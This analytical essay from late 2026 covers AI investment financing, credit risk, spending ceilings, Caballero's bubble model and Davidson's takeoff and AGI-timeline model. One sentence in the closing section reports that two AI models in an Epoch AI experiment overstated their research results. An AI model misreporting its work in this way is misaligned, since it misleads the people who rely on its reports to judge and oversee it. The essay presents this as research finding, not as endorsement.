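Lenders usually raise interest rates before they refuse to lend, and by late 2026 they were charging different borrowers very different rates. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, found a rate of 7% on a loan that relied on a contract with Meta and 8.28% on one that relied on SpaceX's credit. The developer Fermi paid between 12.3% and 16.9% on loans secured on turbines and other equipment. If credit tightened, weaker developers would be the first to drop out.

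Higher interest rates alone may not stop much building, because AI equipment lasts only a few years. Repaying $1 billion over five years takes $244 million a year at 7% interest and $313 million at 17%, an increase of 28%. Over 30 years, a more natural period for a railway, the same change in rates more than doubles the yearly payment, from $81 million to $172 million. A company buying five-year equipment cares more about finding customers than about interest rates. But it has to keep replacing that equipment, so if it relies on borrowing, it needs willing lenders just to maintain its capacity.

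A cut in a borrower's credit rating can do more damage. In July 2026 S&P lowered Oracle from BBB to BBB−, the lowest rating above "junk". FactSet (2026) attributes the downgrade to surging capital expenditure, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. According to PPC Land, S&P expected Oracle's cash deficit to reach nearly $42 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from an earlier forecast of $24 billion, and attributed most of the increase to higher component prices and new contracts. Many pension funds and insurers limit how much junk debt they hold, so another downgrade could force some of them to sell Oracle's bonds.

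Oracle's 20-year bonds already paid 8.65%, compared with 6.15% for Microsoft's. Moltzen also reports that insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost $1 million upfront and $100,000 a year, or at most $1.5 million in total. If lenders could expect to recover 40% of their money from a bankrupt Oracle, the insurer would have to pay $6 million after a default. The price would then be fair if the chance of a default within five years were about one in four. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for taking the risk.

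Trouble could also begin with the separate companies that own the data centres. According to a BIS note quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), these companies might struggle to refinance their loans, private lenders might retreat together in a downturn, and guarantees might be triggered. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers and related borrowers, while life insurers and specialist funds hold the riskier pieces. Nobody knows exactly who would bear the losses, and Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned that this lack of clarity can make a sell-off worse. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed 23 market contacts in the autumn, 87% named AI as a leading risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring.

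Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, argues that credit may determine the pace of AI. He manages corporate bonds at the investment firm Invesco and so has a professional interest in the idea, but the third-quarter accounts support his argument. They also show that if a credit freeze limited Amazon to spending what its business generated, its capital expenditure would fall by 45%, to about $170 billion a year, which is still more than it spent in 2025.

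### The arithmetic of 60% growth

Spending can't keep growing at its present pace for long, even if every lender stays willing to fund it. TrendForce forecasts that nine large companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60% more than in 2026. The table continues that growth under two assumptions about world output. The first holds output constant at Davidson's round figure of $100 trillion, and the second starts at $120 trillion in 2027 and grows 5% a year in dollar terms.

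| | AI spending | Share of a constant $100 trillion | Share of $120 trillion, growing 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.5 trillion | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2029 | $3.8 trillion | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| 2030 | $6.1 trillion | 6.1% | 4.4% |
| 2031 | $9.8 trillion | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| 2032 | $15.7 trillion | 15.7% | 10.3% |

AI spending would pass 10% of world output in four to five years. The world now invests about a quarter of its output in capital of all kinds, including houses, roads and factories, so AI would then take around two-fifths of that money, and about two years later it would take all of it.

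Faster economic growth would not postpone this for long. If AI raised the growth of world output to 20% a year, far above anything on record, spending would still pass 10% of output in a little over seven years. The 25% yearly growth in chip spending that Davidson assumed after wake-up could last longer, between eight and a half and twelve years.

Credit analysts seem to expect a slowdown well before the ceiling. EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026) reports S&P's estimate that the six companies will spend more than $7 trillion on data centres and AI from 2025 to 2030. If the agency's 2027 forecast is right, they will have spent roughly $2.6 trillion of that by the end of that year. That leaves an average of about $1.5 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030, which implies that annual spending growth drops to around 10% or less after 2027.

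A ceiling on spending limits computing power much less strictly. If performance per dollar keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, a constant budget will buy about 49% more computing power each year. But the ceiling does rule out a long period in which budgets and performance per dollar both keep growing as fast as they have since 2023.

### How the loop could run backwards

Spending on data centres could fall even if demand for AI kept growing, but more slowly. Suppose cloud companies own 100 units of equipment, a fifth of it wears out each year, and demand rises by 60%. They buy 20 units to replace what wore out and 60 to expand, or 80 in all. If demand grows by only 20% the following year, they need 32 replacements and 32 additional units, so their purchases fall by 20%, to 64 units.

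Spending cannot keep growing at 60% indefinitely, and the end of that growth could by itself set off a downturn. Investors who bought chipmakers' shares expecting rapid growth would sell, and the chipmakers would immediately have less money to invest in their customers.

A fall in spending would deepen if AI products earned less than investors had hoped, because share prices would drop and lenders would charge more. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in November 2026 that poor returns could cause a large correction in share prices, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). The spending loop would then run in reverse. Developers would have less money for training and research, so their next models would improve less, customers would find fewer new uses for them, and revenue would disappoint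 again.

Lower spending would not reverse technological progress. If a cloud company halved its budget while performance per dollar improved by 49%, it would still buy about three-quarters as much computing power as the year before, and its total capacity would probably keep growing. Chip and memory prices might also fall in a slump, since manufacturers have been selling at very high margins.

Training could suffer more than these figures suggest, though. A developer short of cash has to keep serving the customers who bring in revenue, but it can postpone its next large training run without immediately losing them. Companies that depend on outside investors would face that choice first. Meanwhile, richer competitors could rent unused data centres cheaply and train larger models than before, much as new owners bought telecom cables cheaply after the crash of 2000. A bust might slow the industry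 as a whole while helping the few companies that still had money.

### A mistaken belief with lasting effects

A bust need not undo everything the boom achieved. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether the technology is productive, whether peak share prices are sustainable, and whether the equipment they financed survives. In his model, investors overvalue AI and later discover their mistake, but the economy is still permanently richer.

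In the model, wealthy owners of capital receive a larger share of income, and their savings push down interest rates. This mechanism might also explain why bond yields fell around AI releases. Low interest rates make it worthwhile to maintain a large stock of equipment, so the economy can settle into either a state with little AI equipment and high interest rates or one with a lot of equipment and low rates.

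Investors with accurate beliefs never move the economy from the poor state to the rich one. The cheap savings that would justify a large stock of equipment don't exist until that stock is in place, so the first investors would lose money. Caballero's investors make the move because they mistakenly expect an extra return. That belief raises the price of AI equipment above the cost of building it, and they build more. As evidence comes in, the belief fades:

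**extra return expected after *t* years = extra return expected at first ÷ (1 + learning speed × *t*)**

Suppose investors at first expect six additional percentage points a year, and the boom lasts only while they expect at least three. With a learning speed of 0.5 a year, their expectation falls to three points after two years. With a speed of 0.1, it takes ten. In the model itself, the minimum expectation needed to sustain the boom falls as equipment accumulates, and above a certain amount of equipment none is needed. If the economy reaches that amount before investors' expectation falls below the minimum, prices fall back but the economy continues to the rich state without the mistaken belief. If the expectation falls below the minimum first, prices drop suddenly, and investors don't fully replace the additional equipment as it gradually wears out. Caballero also shows that above some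 learning speed, no initial belief is strong enough to bring the economy to the rich state.

In the model, wages never drop below their starting level, whether the boom succeeds or fails. They are higher in the rich state, though workers get a smaller share of income. If the boom fails, the owners of capital bear the loss, because they consume less to finance the boom and then the price of their assets falls.

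Caballero assumes that investors overvalue AI until they see that it earns less than they hoped, whereas Davidson assumes that they undervalue it until they see it work. Visible automation would encourage spending in both cases, because it would convince Davidson's investors of AI's value and keep Caballero's from losing confidence. Without it, Davidson's investors would continue at their old pace, but Caballero's boom would collapse.

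Caballero chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to fit data, so his model can't be used to predict whether the current boom will last long enough. The model also has no banks or debts, so nobody in it goes bankrupt, and it probably understates the harm from a failed boom. The short life of chips is another reason for caution. Railway track laid in 1847 was still useful decades later, but most AI equipment bought in 2027 will be obsolete by 2033. However, the model also leaves out research. Better algorithms don't wear out, and buildings and power connections wear out more slowly than chips, so a failed AI boom might leave more behind than the one in Caballero's model.

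### Whether revenue or rivalry would keep spending up

Those who doubt a bust is coming point out that customers are already paying. Anthropic's revenue was on course to grow more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and developers could not meet all the demand. The largest spenders are also much stronger financially than the young telecom companies of the 1990s. According to CFO Dive, S&P Global judged that the AI boom did not yet carry the financial risks that made the dot-com boom vulnerable, although the companies' cash cushion was shrinking. Meta's free cash flow, for example, fell 91% in a year to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026.

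However, revenue has to grow enormously to justify the spending. If the $1.5 trillion of 2027 all went into equipment that lasted five years and was financed at 7% interest, the owners would have to collect about $366 billion a year, on top of their running costs, to cover that one year's purchases. The true figure is lower, since buildings last longer and some of the equipment serves older businesses such as advertising. But even a few hundred billion dollars a year is many times what OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the end of 2025, and the owners would need additional revenue to cover their 2028 purchases.

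Much of the existing revenue also comes from a few customers. FactSet names dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as a weakness of several of the cloud companies. These two developers pay partly with money from investors, including the cloud companies themselves. If investors lost confidence and cut funding, the cloud companies would lose some of the revenue that seems to prove demand.

Rivalry also supports spending, because companies that fear falling behind may build even when they doubt they will profit. Microsoft's brief retreat in 2024 and quick return fit this account. But rivalry affects only how much companies want to spend, and they still need the money. Amazon, which has a large income, can keep building for longer than a developer that pays 17% interest on its loans. Revenue and rivalry together make a return to 2023 budgets unlikely, but spending could still fall by a third or a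 half from a peak in 2027.

### Recognition that leads to restraint

Many people who understand what AI can do want less of it, contrary to what the wake-up hypothesis assumes. Someone who fears losing a job to AI recognises its economic potential as clearly as an investor does. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), the polling organisation AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

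The poll doesn't show what these people would give up to slow AI down, or whether the issue would decide their vote. National opinion has limited effect on a company's budget until a legislature acts. Local opinion can matter sooner, because a data centre needs land, planning permission, water and a connection to the grid. Its neighbours put up with the noise and worry about their electricity bills, while most of the benefits go to users and shareholders elsewhere. Once built, it employs few people for its size.

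Local opposition mostly moves data centres elsewhere, because a developer turned away by one county can try the next. It reduces total spending only when many places refuse at once or a state or national government sets a limit. Delays are still expensive. If a dispute left a finished $35 billion campus without power for six months, interest at 7% would cost $1.2 billion, and chips with a five-year useful life would lose a tenth of it. Moltzen links to a report that Edged Compute, a data-centre company, had its debt downgraded after a delay in getting power.

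AI developers may also restrain themselves. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, which The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

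Their suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and lower scores are better. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI on the idea but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

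An agreement to limit AI capability would not necessarily limit spending, because companies could still build data centres to serve more customers with the AI it allowed. It would remove part of the reward for a much larger training run, and it might weaken the fear of falling behind that now drives some budgets. Investors who had paid for the chance of superintelligence would probably pay less. These effects depend on every leading developer joining, including Chinese companies, and by early December 2026 OpenAI had only made a proposal.

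### Governments that spend more

Other leaders have decided to spend on the same technology. The Xinhua report *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) covered a meeting of European leaders in Dublin that month and described plans for seven "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological independence.

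The gigafactory plan is small for the industry. Its €30 billion would pay for roughly one campus like Amazon's in New Carlisle, which has about 3% of the world's current AI computing power. The larger sum that von der Leyen said was needed would matter, but no one had yet provided it.

The United States and China began to subsidise chip production earlier. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for factories, and in 2024 China created a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Both governments wanted secure supplies of chips for many purposes, and the American law came before ChatGPT, so neither programme is good evidence that visible automation leads governments to spend more. Together with the European plan, the two programmes come to around $120 billion over several years, a sixth of what the four largest cloud companies expected to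 spend in 2026 alone.

Governments can do more for AI spending by removing obstacles than by paying for data centres. They can speed up planning approval for power lines, lend to projects that private lenders consider too risky, or promise to buy computing power. In one American case listed by Cape Fear Advisors, the developer SB Energy was still waiting in December 2026 for a government funding agreement before building a group of power plants.

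If private investors lost confidence, a government that saw AI as a strategic race might fund it instead. A programme that took the same share of the American economy as Apollo did at its peak, 0.4%, would cost about $130 billion a year. That would be enough to sustain several leading laboratories and their largest training runs during a bust. But it is less than a fifth of what the four cloud companies were spending in 2026, so chipmakers and data-centre builders would still lose most of their business unless government spending came closer to wartime levels.

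## How the feedback loop changes the date and speed of takeoff

In Davidson's central case, AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20% of them. The estimates of how long it would take to close that gap range from 3 to 15 years, depending on what goes into the calculation:

| | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Bio Anchors' growth rates, before spending reaches its ceiling | 11 |
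| Bio Anchors' growth rates, after the ceiling | 15 |
| Davidson's simple calculation with wake-up | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model without AI automation | about 12 |
| Full Takeoff Model with AI automation | about 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs of the full model | about 3 |

### What human spending does by itself

At Cotra's rates in Bio Anchors, effective compute grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and by 0.26 after spending reaches its ceiling. Wake-up makes effective compute grow faster. In Davidson's simple calculation, developers cover one of the four orders of magnitude by moving more of the world's chips into the largest training run, and the other three in about eight years, at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

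Most of the time saved comes from concentrating chips. Without it, developers would need ten years to cover all four orders of magnitude at 0.4 a year, only about one year less than at Cotra's faster pace. Concentrating chips saves another two and a half years. It would save a larger share of the time if the gap were smaller. For a hundredfold gap, it would cover one of the two orders of magnitude, and the other would take only two or three years.

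The Full Takeoff Model includes several delays that the simple calculation leaves out, and they lengthen takeoff from 8 years to about 12. New chip designs take time to reach factories, for example, and researchers who join a field in a rush partly duplicate one another's work. When chip production speeds up, growth in the total stock of chips also takes years to catch up. Suppose chip production has grown at 10% a year for a long time and no chips wear out. If production then starts growing at 22%, the stock will still be growing at less than 16% a year five years later.

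The 12-year result is no faster than Bio Anchors' rates imply, but this does not show that wake-up has no effect, because the Bio Anchors figures leave out the same delays. A fair test would compare the full model with and without wake-up, but Davidson's summary compares it only with and without AI automation.

### What AI adds

Automating half the tasks in a research field at least doubles its output, because people move to the other half. Output can rise further if there are many more AIs than there were people, though the remaining human tasks hold it back. Davidson's best guess about the strength of that bottleneck gives a range:

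**research output multiplies by between 1 ÷ (1 − *x*) and 1 ÷ (1 − *x*)³, where *x* is the share of tasks automated**

Automating 20% of the tasks multiplies output by 1.25 to about 2, automating 50% by 2 to 8, and automating 75% by 4 to 64. Human spending cannot match the larger gains quickly, because at Davidson's growth rates after wake-up it takes 2.8 years to double for software research and about four for chip research.

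At first, however, human spending contributes more than automation. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that automation's effect on chips and algorithms becomes significant relative to rising human investment when AI has taken over about 25% of cognitive tasks, and that its effect on the money spent on computation does so at about 45%. Both figures would be somewhat higher if the calculation allowed for bottlenecks. Human spending therefore has its largest relative effect between wake-up at 6% and roughly the start of takeoff.

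Most of the acceleration comes shortly before full automation. In Davidson's median results, computation per dollar doubles every 3.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away. Two years before full automation, both double every 1.2 years. One year before, computation per dollar doubles every 0.3 years and algorithmic efficiency every 0.2 years.

An appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* compares takeoff with and without AI automation in five scenarios. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" here describe how much compute it takes to train AGI:

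| Scenario | Years with automation | Years without | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy AGI, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 | 4.5 times |
| Medium, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 | 2.8 times |
| Hard AGI, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 | 4.1 times |
| Medium, aggressive assumptions | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 times |
| Medium, cautious assumptions | 27.0 | 46.5 | 1.7 times |

Without automation, the medium case takes 14 years, rather than the 12 given in Davidson's summary. He puts the overall speed-up at about 2.5 times, though in these scenarios it ranges from 1.7 to 4.5 times. With aggressive assumptions, people can take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them in less than a year without help from AI. Human spending can therefore produce a very fast takeoff by itself, but only if the gap is small and developers can quickly concentrate many more chips.

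The comparison probably gives automation too much credit, because automation in the model partly depends on wake-up. After wake-up, the share of the world's computing power that runs AIs on software research rises quickly to about 20%. Someone has to pay for those chips or divert them from paying customers, so a laboratory whose investors had not woken up might have AI that could do the research but too little computing power to run it on that scale.

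### Why the median is three years

The five-year figure comes from a single simulation with Davidson's best guess for every input. For the three-year median, he and Epoch AI ran 10,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random between cautious and aggressive values. Some combinations were impossible. For example, if AGI needs only slightly more compute than existing systems, the gap between the compute needed to automate 20% of tasks and 100% of tasks cannot be very large. Removing such cases reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortened the median takeoff to about four years. Davidson also allowed for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work, which shortened the median takeoff to about three years.

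The runs vary widely around the median. Takeoff lasts less than 0.8 years in a tenth of them and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson's own forecast also has a median of three years but a wider spread, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He gives more weight than the model does to a sudden jump in ability, and also to slow deployment and laborious data gathering.

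### How much the threshold and later growth rates matter

Davidson tested the model by changing one input at a time from its cautious to its aggressive value. The inputs that mattered most for the length of takeoff were, in order:

1. how much compute it takes to train AGI
2. the size of the effective FLOP gap
3. how much effort researchers waste when more of them work at once
4. the return to software research
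5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how strongly the tasks that people still do hold research back
7. how far longer thinking can substitute for a larger training run

This list includes neither the wake-up threshold nor the growth of human spending. The first input, the compute required for AGI, matters far more. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7.

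Testing one input at a time may understate the importance of wake-up, because after a wake-up investors would probably spend more on chips, training and research at once. In the 10,000 simulations, Davidson assumed that fast growth in one kind of spending usually goes with fast growth in the others. But those simulations also varied the other inputs, so their results do not isolate the effect of spending.

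A rough calculation indicates how much the wake-up threshold matters. Suppose that before wake-up, spending on chips grows at a continuous rate of 12% a year, the middle of the recent range Davidson gives, while computation per dollar and algorithms improve at 25% each. Effective compute then grows by 0.27 orders of magnitude a year, compared with 0.4 in the slower phase after wake-up. A one-year delay in wake-up therefore loses 0.13 orders of magnitude, or about four months of progress at the later pace, if developers finish concentrating their chips before AGI arrives. If they are still doing so when AGI arrives, the loss is about seven months.

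Raising the threshold from 3% of tasks to 15% delays wake-up by about three years at the original model's pace, but by this calculation it would delay AGI by only one to two years. The calculation ignores AI automation, but it shows why a disagreement about when investors will notice automation leads to a smaller disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

The growth rate of spending on chips after wake-up has little effect either, at least when AGI is close. A forecaster who revised Davidson's model in 2025 tried raising that rate from 19% to 40% a year, and takeoff became only about four months shorter. If takeoff lasts only a few years, faster growth in chip production has little time to add up.

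### From the length of takeoff to the date of AGI

Davidson also compared his dates with those of Bio Anchors, using the same assumptions about how hard AGI is:

| Compute to train AGI with 2020 algorithms | Gap from 20% to 100% | Bio Anchors | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 10^33 FLOP | 1,000-fold | 2043 | 2038 |
| about 10^36 FLOP | 10,000-fold | 2050 | 2044 |
| about 10^39 FLOP | millionfold | 2062 | 2050 |

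Davidson lists the difference in the last row as 8 years, although the dates are 12 years apart. The comparison slightly understates the change, because the Bio Anchors dates are for transformative AI and his are for full automation of cognitive work, which is harder.

He attributes about six years of the shift to AI systems that speed up progress before AGI arrives, and about two years to faster growth in spending on training runs. Other features of his model delay AGI, so the net change in the central case is six years instead of eight. Wake-up accounts for roughly a quarter of the eight years. Its full share is somewhat larger, because the six years he attributes to AI systems include the effect of a growing economy on AI budgets, and because wake-up also funds some of the research that AI does.

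The forecast date depends on the version of the model. The best-guess simulation in this comparison gives 2044, while the median of the 10,000 runs is 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median of 2053. The original interactive version gave about 2040. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. In a tenth of the runs AI can do everything before 2030, and in at least another tenth it still can't by 2100.

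### Early and late recognition

The timing of wake-up affects the length of takeoff more than the date on which it ends. Suppose developers have room to concentrate a hundred times more computing power in the largest run, and all other progress adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. If investors wake up early, developers use that room before AI reaches 20% of tasks. If investors wake up late, developers use it all at once when AI gets there:

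| | Early recognition | Late recognition |
|---|---|---|
| AI could automate 20% of tasks | 2030 | 2035 |
| AI could automate all tasks | 2040 | 2040 |
| Length of takeoff | 10 years | 5 years |

AGI arrives in the same year because both groups of developers eventually scale up by the same amount. Early recognition brings it forward only through other effects, which are that research funding has longer to build up and that AI able to do 20% of tasks starts helping with the research five years sooner. With these effects included, early recognition leads to an earlier AGI and a slower final stretch.

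Late recognition could make the move from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100% extremely fast. If full automation takes only a hundred times as much compute as 20% automation, the single huge chip purchase described in the *Takeoff speeds report* could close the gap within about a year. This is more likely if AGI is easy to train, because takeoff would then begin while the largest training run still used only a small share of the world's chips.

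Such a leap is compatible with smooth progress. The report accepts Christiano's argument that a slightly worse AI would come before a world-changing one, but points out that the argument doesn't establish how long before. The gap might be a year or a second, and investors can respond only if they have enough time to build something.

People who worry about AI have reasons to prefer slower progress in the final stretch of AI development. They would have more time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems similar to the dangerous ones. More companies and countries could keep up, so a single developer would be less likely to gain overwhelming power. Scaling up training early is one way to prevent a sudden leap, because it leaves little room for further scaling when AI becomes very capable.

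The report warns that using up the room for larger training runs early could backfire. Doing so makes the final stretch longer, but making training runs much larger might itself cause wake-up. AGI could then arrive many years sooner, leaving less time for safety research and other preparations.

The investment boom since 2023 looks like early recognition of AI's economic potential, because it began long before AI could do 20% of tasks. It has still left some room for larger training runs, since the world's stock of chips has grown quickly too. But a single developer would struggle to gather enough of those chips for a run a hundred times larger, and would probably need a merger, a government programme or a very large purchase to do it.

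### Whether a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI

In Davidson's model, a slower takeoff generally means that AGI arrives sooner, for a given difficulty of AGI. Suppose training AGI takes 10^36 FLOP. If AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP, it starts speeding up research much sooner than if it needs 10^34. With the lower requirement, takeoff starts earlier and lasts longer, but still ends earlier. When Davidson tried different settings, making takeoff two years shorter delayed AGI by about three years.

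The critic who examined the model's code accepts that this follows from the model but doubts that it is true in the real world. Davidson widens the gap while holding the other inputs fixed, but whatever makes takeoff slow may also delay AGI in other ways.

In the critic's example, companies struggle to fit AI into their work once it has taken over the easy tasks. That would widen the gap, and it might also mean that AI is a poor substitute for people in research and that companies will pay only for systems that are cheap to run. The critic therefore changed three inputs together, widening the gap from 10,000-fold to 10-million-fold, making the remaining human tasks a tighter bottleneck, and no longer letting long thinking substitute for a larger training run. With these changes, takeoff was slower and AGI arrived later.

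The tighter bottleneck lowers the exponent in the formula for research output from 3 to 1.8, so automating half the tasks multiplies output by at most 3.5 instead of 8. The third change may matter even more, since Davidson found that allowing long thinking to substitute for training brings AGI about five years closer. But it is also the least convincing of the three, because a laboratory could run an expensive system on its own research even if no customer would pay for it.

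The critic is still right about the logic. Davidson's rule applies when only the gap changes, but someone who learns that takeoff will be slow has usually also learned something else. If they learned that investors recognised AI's value early, AGI should come sooner, in line with the rule, but if they learned that training data for the harder tasks is scarce, AGI may come later.

Davidson also found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years in the model unless AGI would take at least 10^38 FLOP to train. He argued that AI was already improving quickly and would probably improve faster once it could do 20% of tasks, so ten years would be enough for anything but a very difficult goal. The critic replied with a case in which AI automates the easy tasks, scarce data holds up the rest, and disappointed investors cut their funding. Takeoff could then be slow even if AGI needed only moderate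 compute. The model can't produce this outcome because its investors never lose interest after they wake up.

### The 2025 revision and "crunch time"

The forecaster who revised the model in 2025 used the name "crunch time" for the years between wake-up and full automation. The revision rests on two changes. First, it uses Epoch AI's estimates of recent progress, which put the growth of effective compute at about twelvefold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Second, it assumes that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Either change brings full automation much closer:

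| | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive version | 2040 |
| With faster growth of effective compute | late 2034 |
| With 2.5% of research tasks automatable in 2024 | 2032 |
| With both changes | late 2028 |

The second change lowers the estimated effective compute needed for AGI. The forecaster put the largest systems of 2024 at about 10^27 FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms. In Davidson's central case, going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If AI had already reached 2.5%, a little over five orders of magnitude remained, so AGI would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36.

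The 2.5% is a judgement, and the forecaster considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. In one set of research-engineering problems, the best systems of late 2024 did about as well as human experts who worked for four hours. Such problems are short and have clear scores, while research also involves choosing what to work on and keeping a project going for months. The forecaster worked out three scenarios, in which AI could do everything by the end of 2026 (aggressive), in 2027 or 2028 (central), or around 2035 (cautious). The average date was about 2030.

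The aggressive scenario was too fast, since in November 2026 the best AI agent Anthropic tested still failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The central scenario assumed that the leading systems of 2027 would be trained in data centres costing about $10 billion. That was too low, since Amazon's campus for Anthropic cost $35 billion.

The forecaster also predicted that most of society would wake up in 2026. Investment in chips, energy and AI developers would surge, governments would pay closer attention, and AI would cause mass layoffs in some industries. In this account, wake-up required trillions of dollars across the whole supply chain, so the hundreds of billions that companies had announced by early 2025 did not count.

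By December 2026 part of this had come true. AI budgets and public concern had grown, but spending by the largest cloud companies had not risen above its earlier trend, and even call centres had lost only a small share of their jobs.

Two changes moved the forecast from 2040 to 2028: a correction to the starting trend and a correction to the estimate of what AI could already do. Neither concerns wake-up, though past spending still explains much of the twelvefold growth. In the central scenario, people do most of the research and supply most of the growth until 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of research tasks. Without help from AI, larger data centres and human research would still produce full automation by about 2030. AI-run research brings that date forward by only a year or two.

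### Money or AI-run research

Forecasts at the end of 2026 rely much more on research done by AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

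Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Unlike Davidson's wake-up argument, this one would hold even if no investor changed their mind. It also concerns a different milestone, AI that can replace the best AI researchers. Such AI might still be unable to do some other kinds of cognitive work, although Davidson's model suggests that AI would be able to do them soon afterwards.

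Anthropic's own estimate supports the same conclusion. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

If leading 26% of the work meant automating 26% of the tasks, Davidson's formula would imply that research output was between 1.35 and 2.5 times what people alone would produce. That much automation would also put the company just past the point where the *Takeoff speeds report* expects automation to become significant compared with human investment. But people still spend time supervising the projects that Claude leads, and those projects may be the easier ones. The share also can't keep growing at the same rate, because it would pass 100% in less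 than three months.

Experiments give reason to doubt that AI can yet replace researchers' judgement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Newer models did better, but they had already seen the method. AI may therefore be speeding up research mostly by writing code and running experiments, while people still supply the best ideas.

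AI-run research could eventually speed itself up without extra chips, because better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, progress accelerates if doubling all past software research more than doubles the efficiency of algorithms. With Davidson's return of 1.25, each doubling of research raises efficiency 2.4-fold. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but 2.4 times as many AIs are available to do it, so it takes about 16% less time. With a return of 0.8, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and progress would slow unless someone bought more chips.

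The report estimates that when AGI first arrives, doubling the efficiency of algorithms might take about 4 million years of human research. A tenth of the computing power used for a 10^32 FLOP training run could run about 100 million AGIs, which would do that much work in roughly two weeks, though the report's own estimate is about a month. Davidson expects AI to go from AGI to far beyond human ability in less than a year. He adds that the need for large experiments could slow this down. Experiments use chips, so budgets would again limit progress.

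The spending boom since 2023 also made it possible for AI to do research in 2026, by paying for the training runs that produced these systems and the chips they run on. Further spending has less effect on forecasts with the earliest dates, because data centres and chip factories take years to build. Money that investors commit in December 2026 would mostly come too late to affect an AI breakthrough in 2027, beyond moving existing chips from one use to another. If AI-run research falls short and AGI is still ten years away, there will be time to build new factories, and forecasts will again depend heavily on how long investors keep paying for them.
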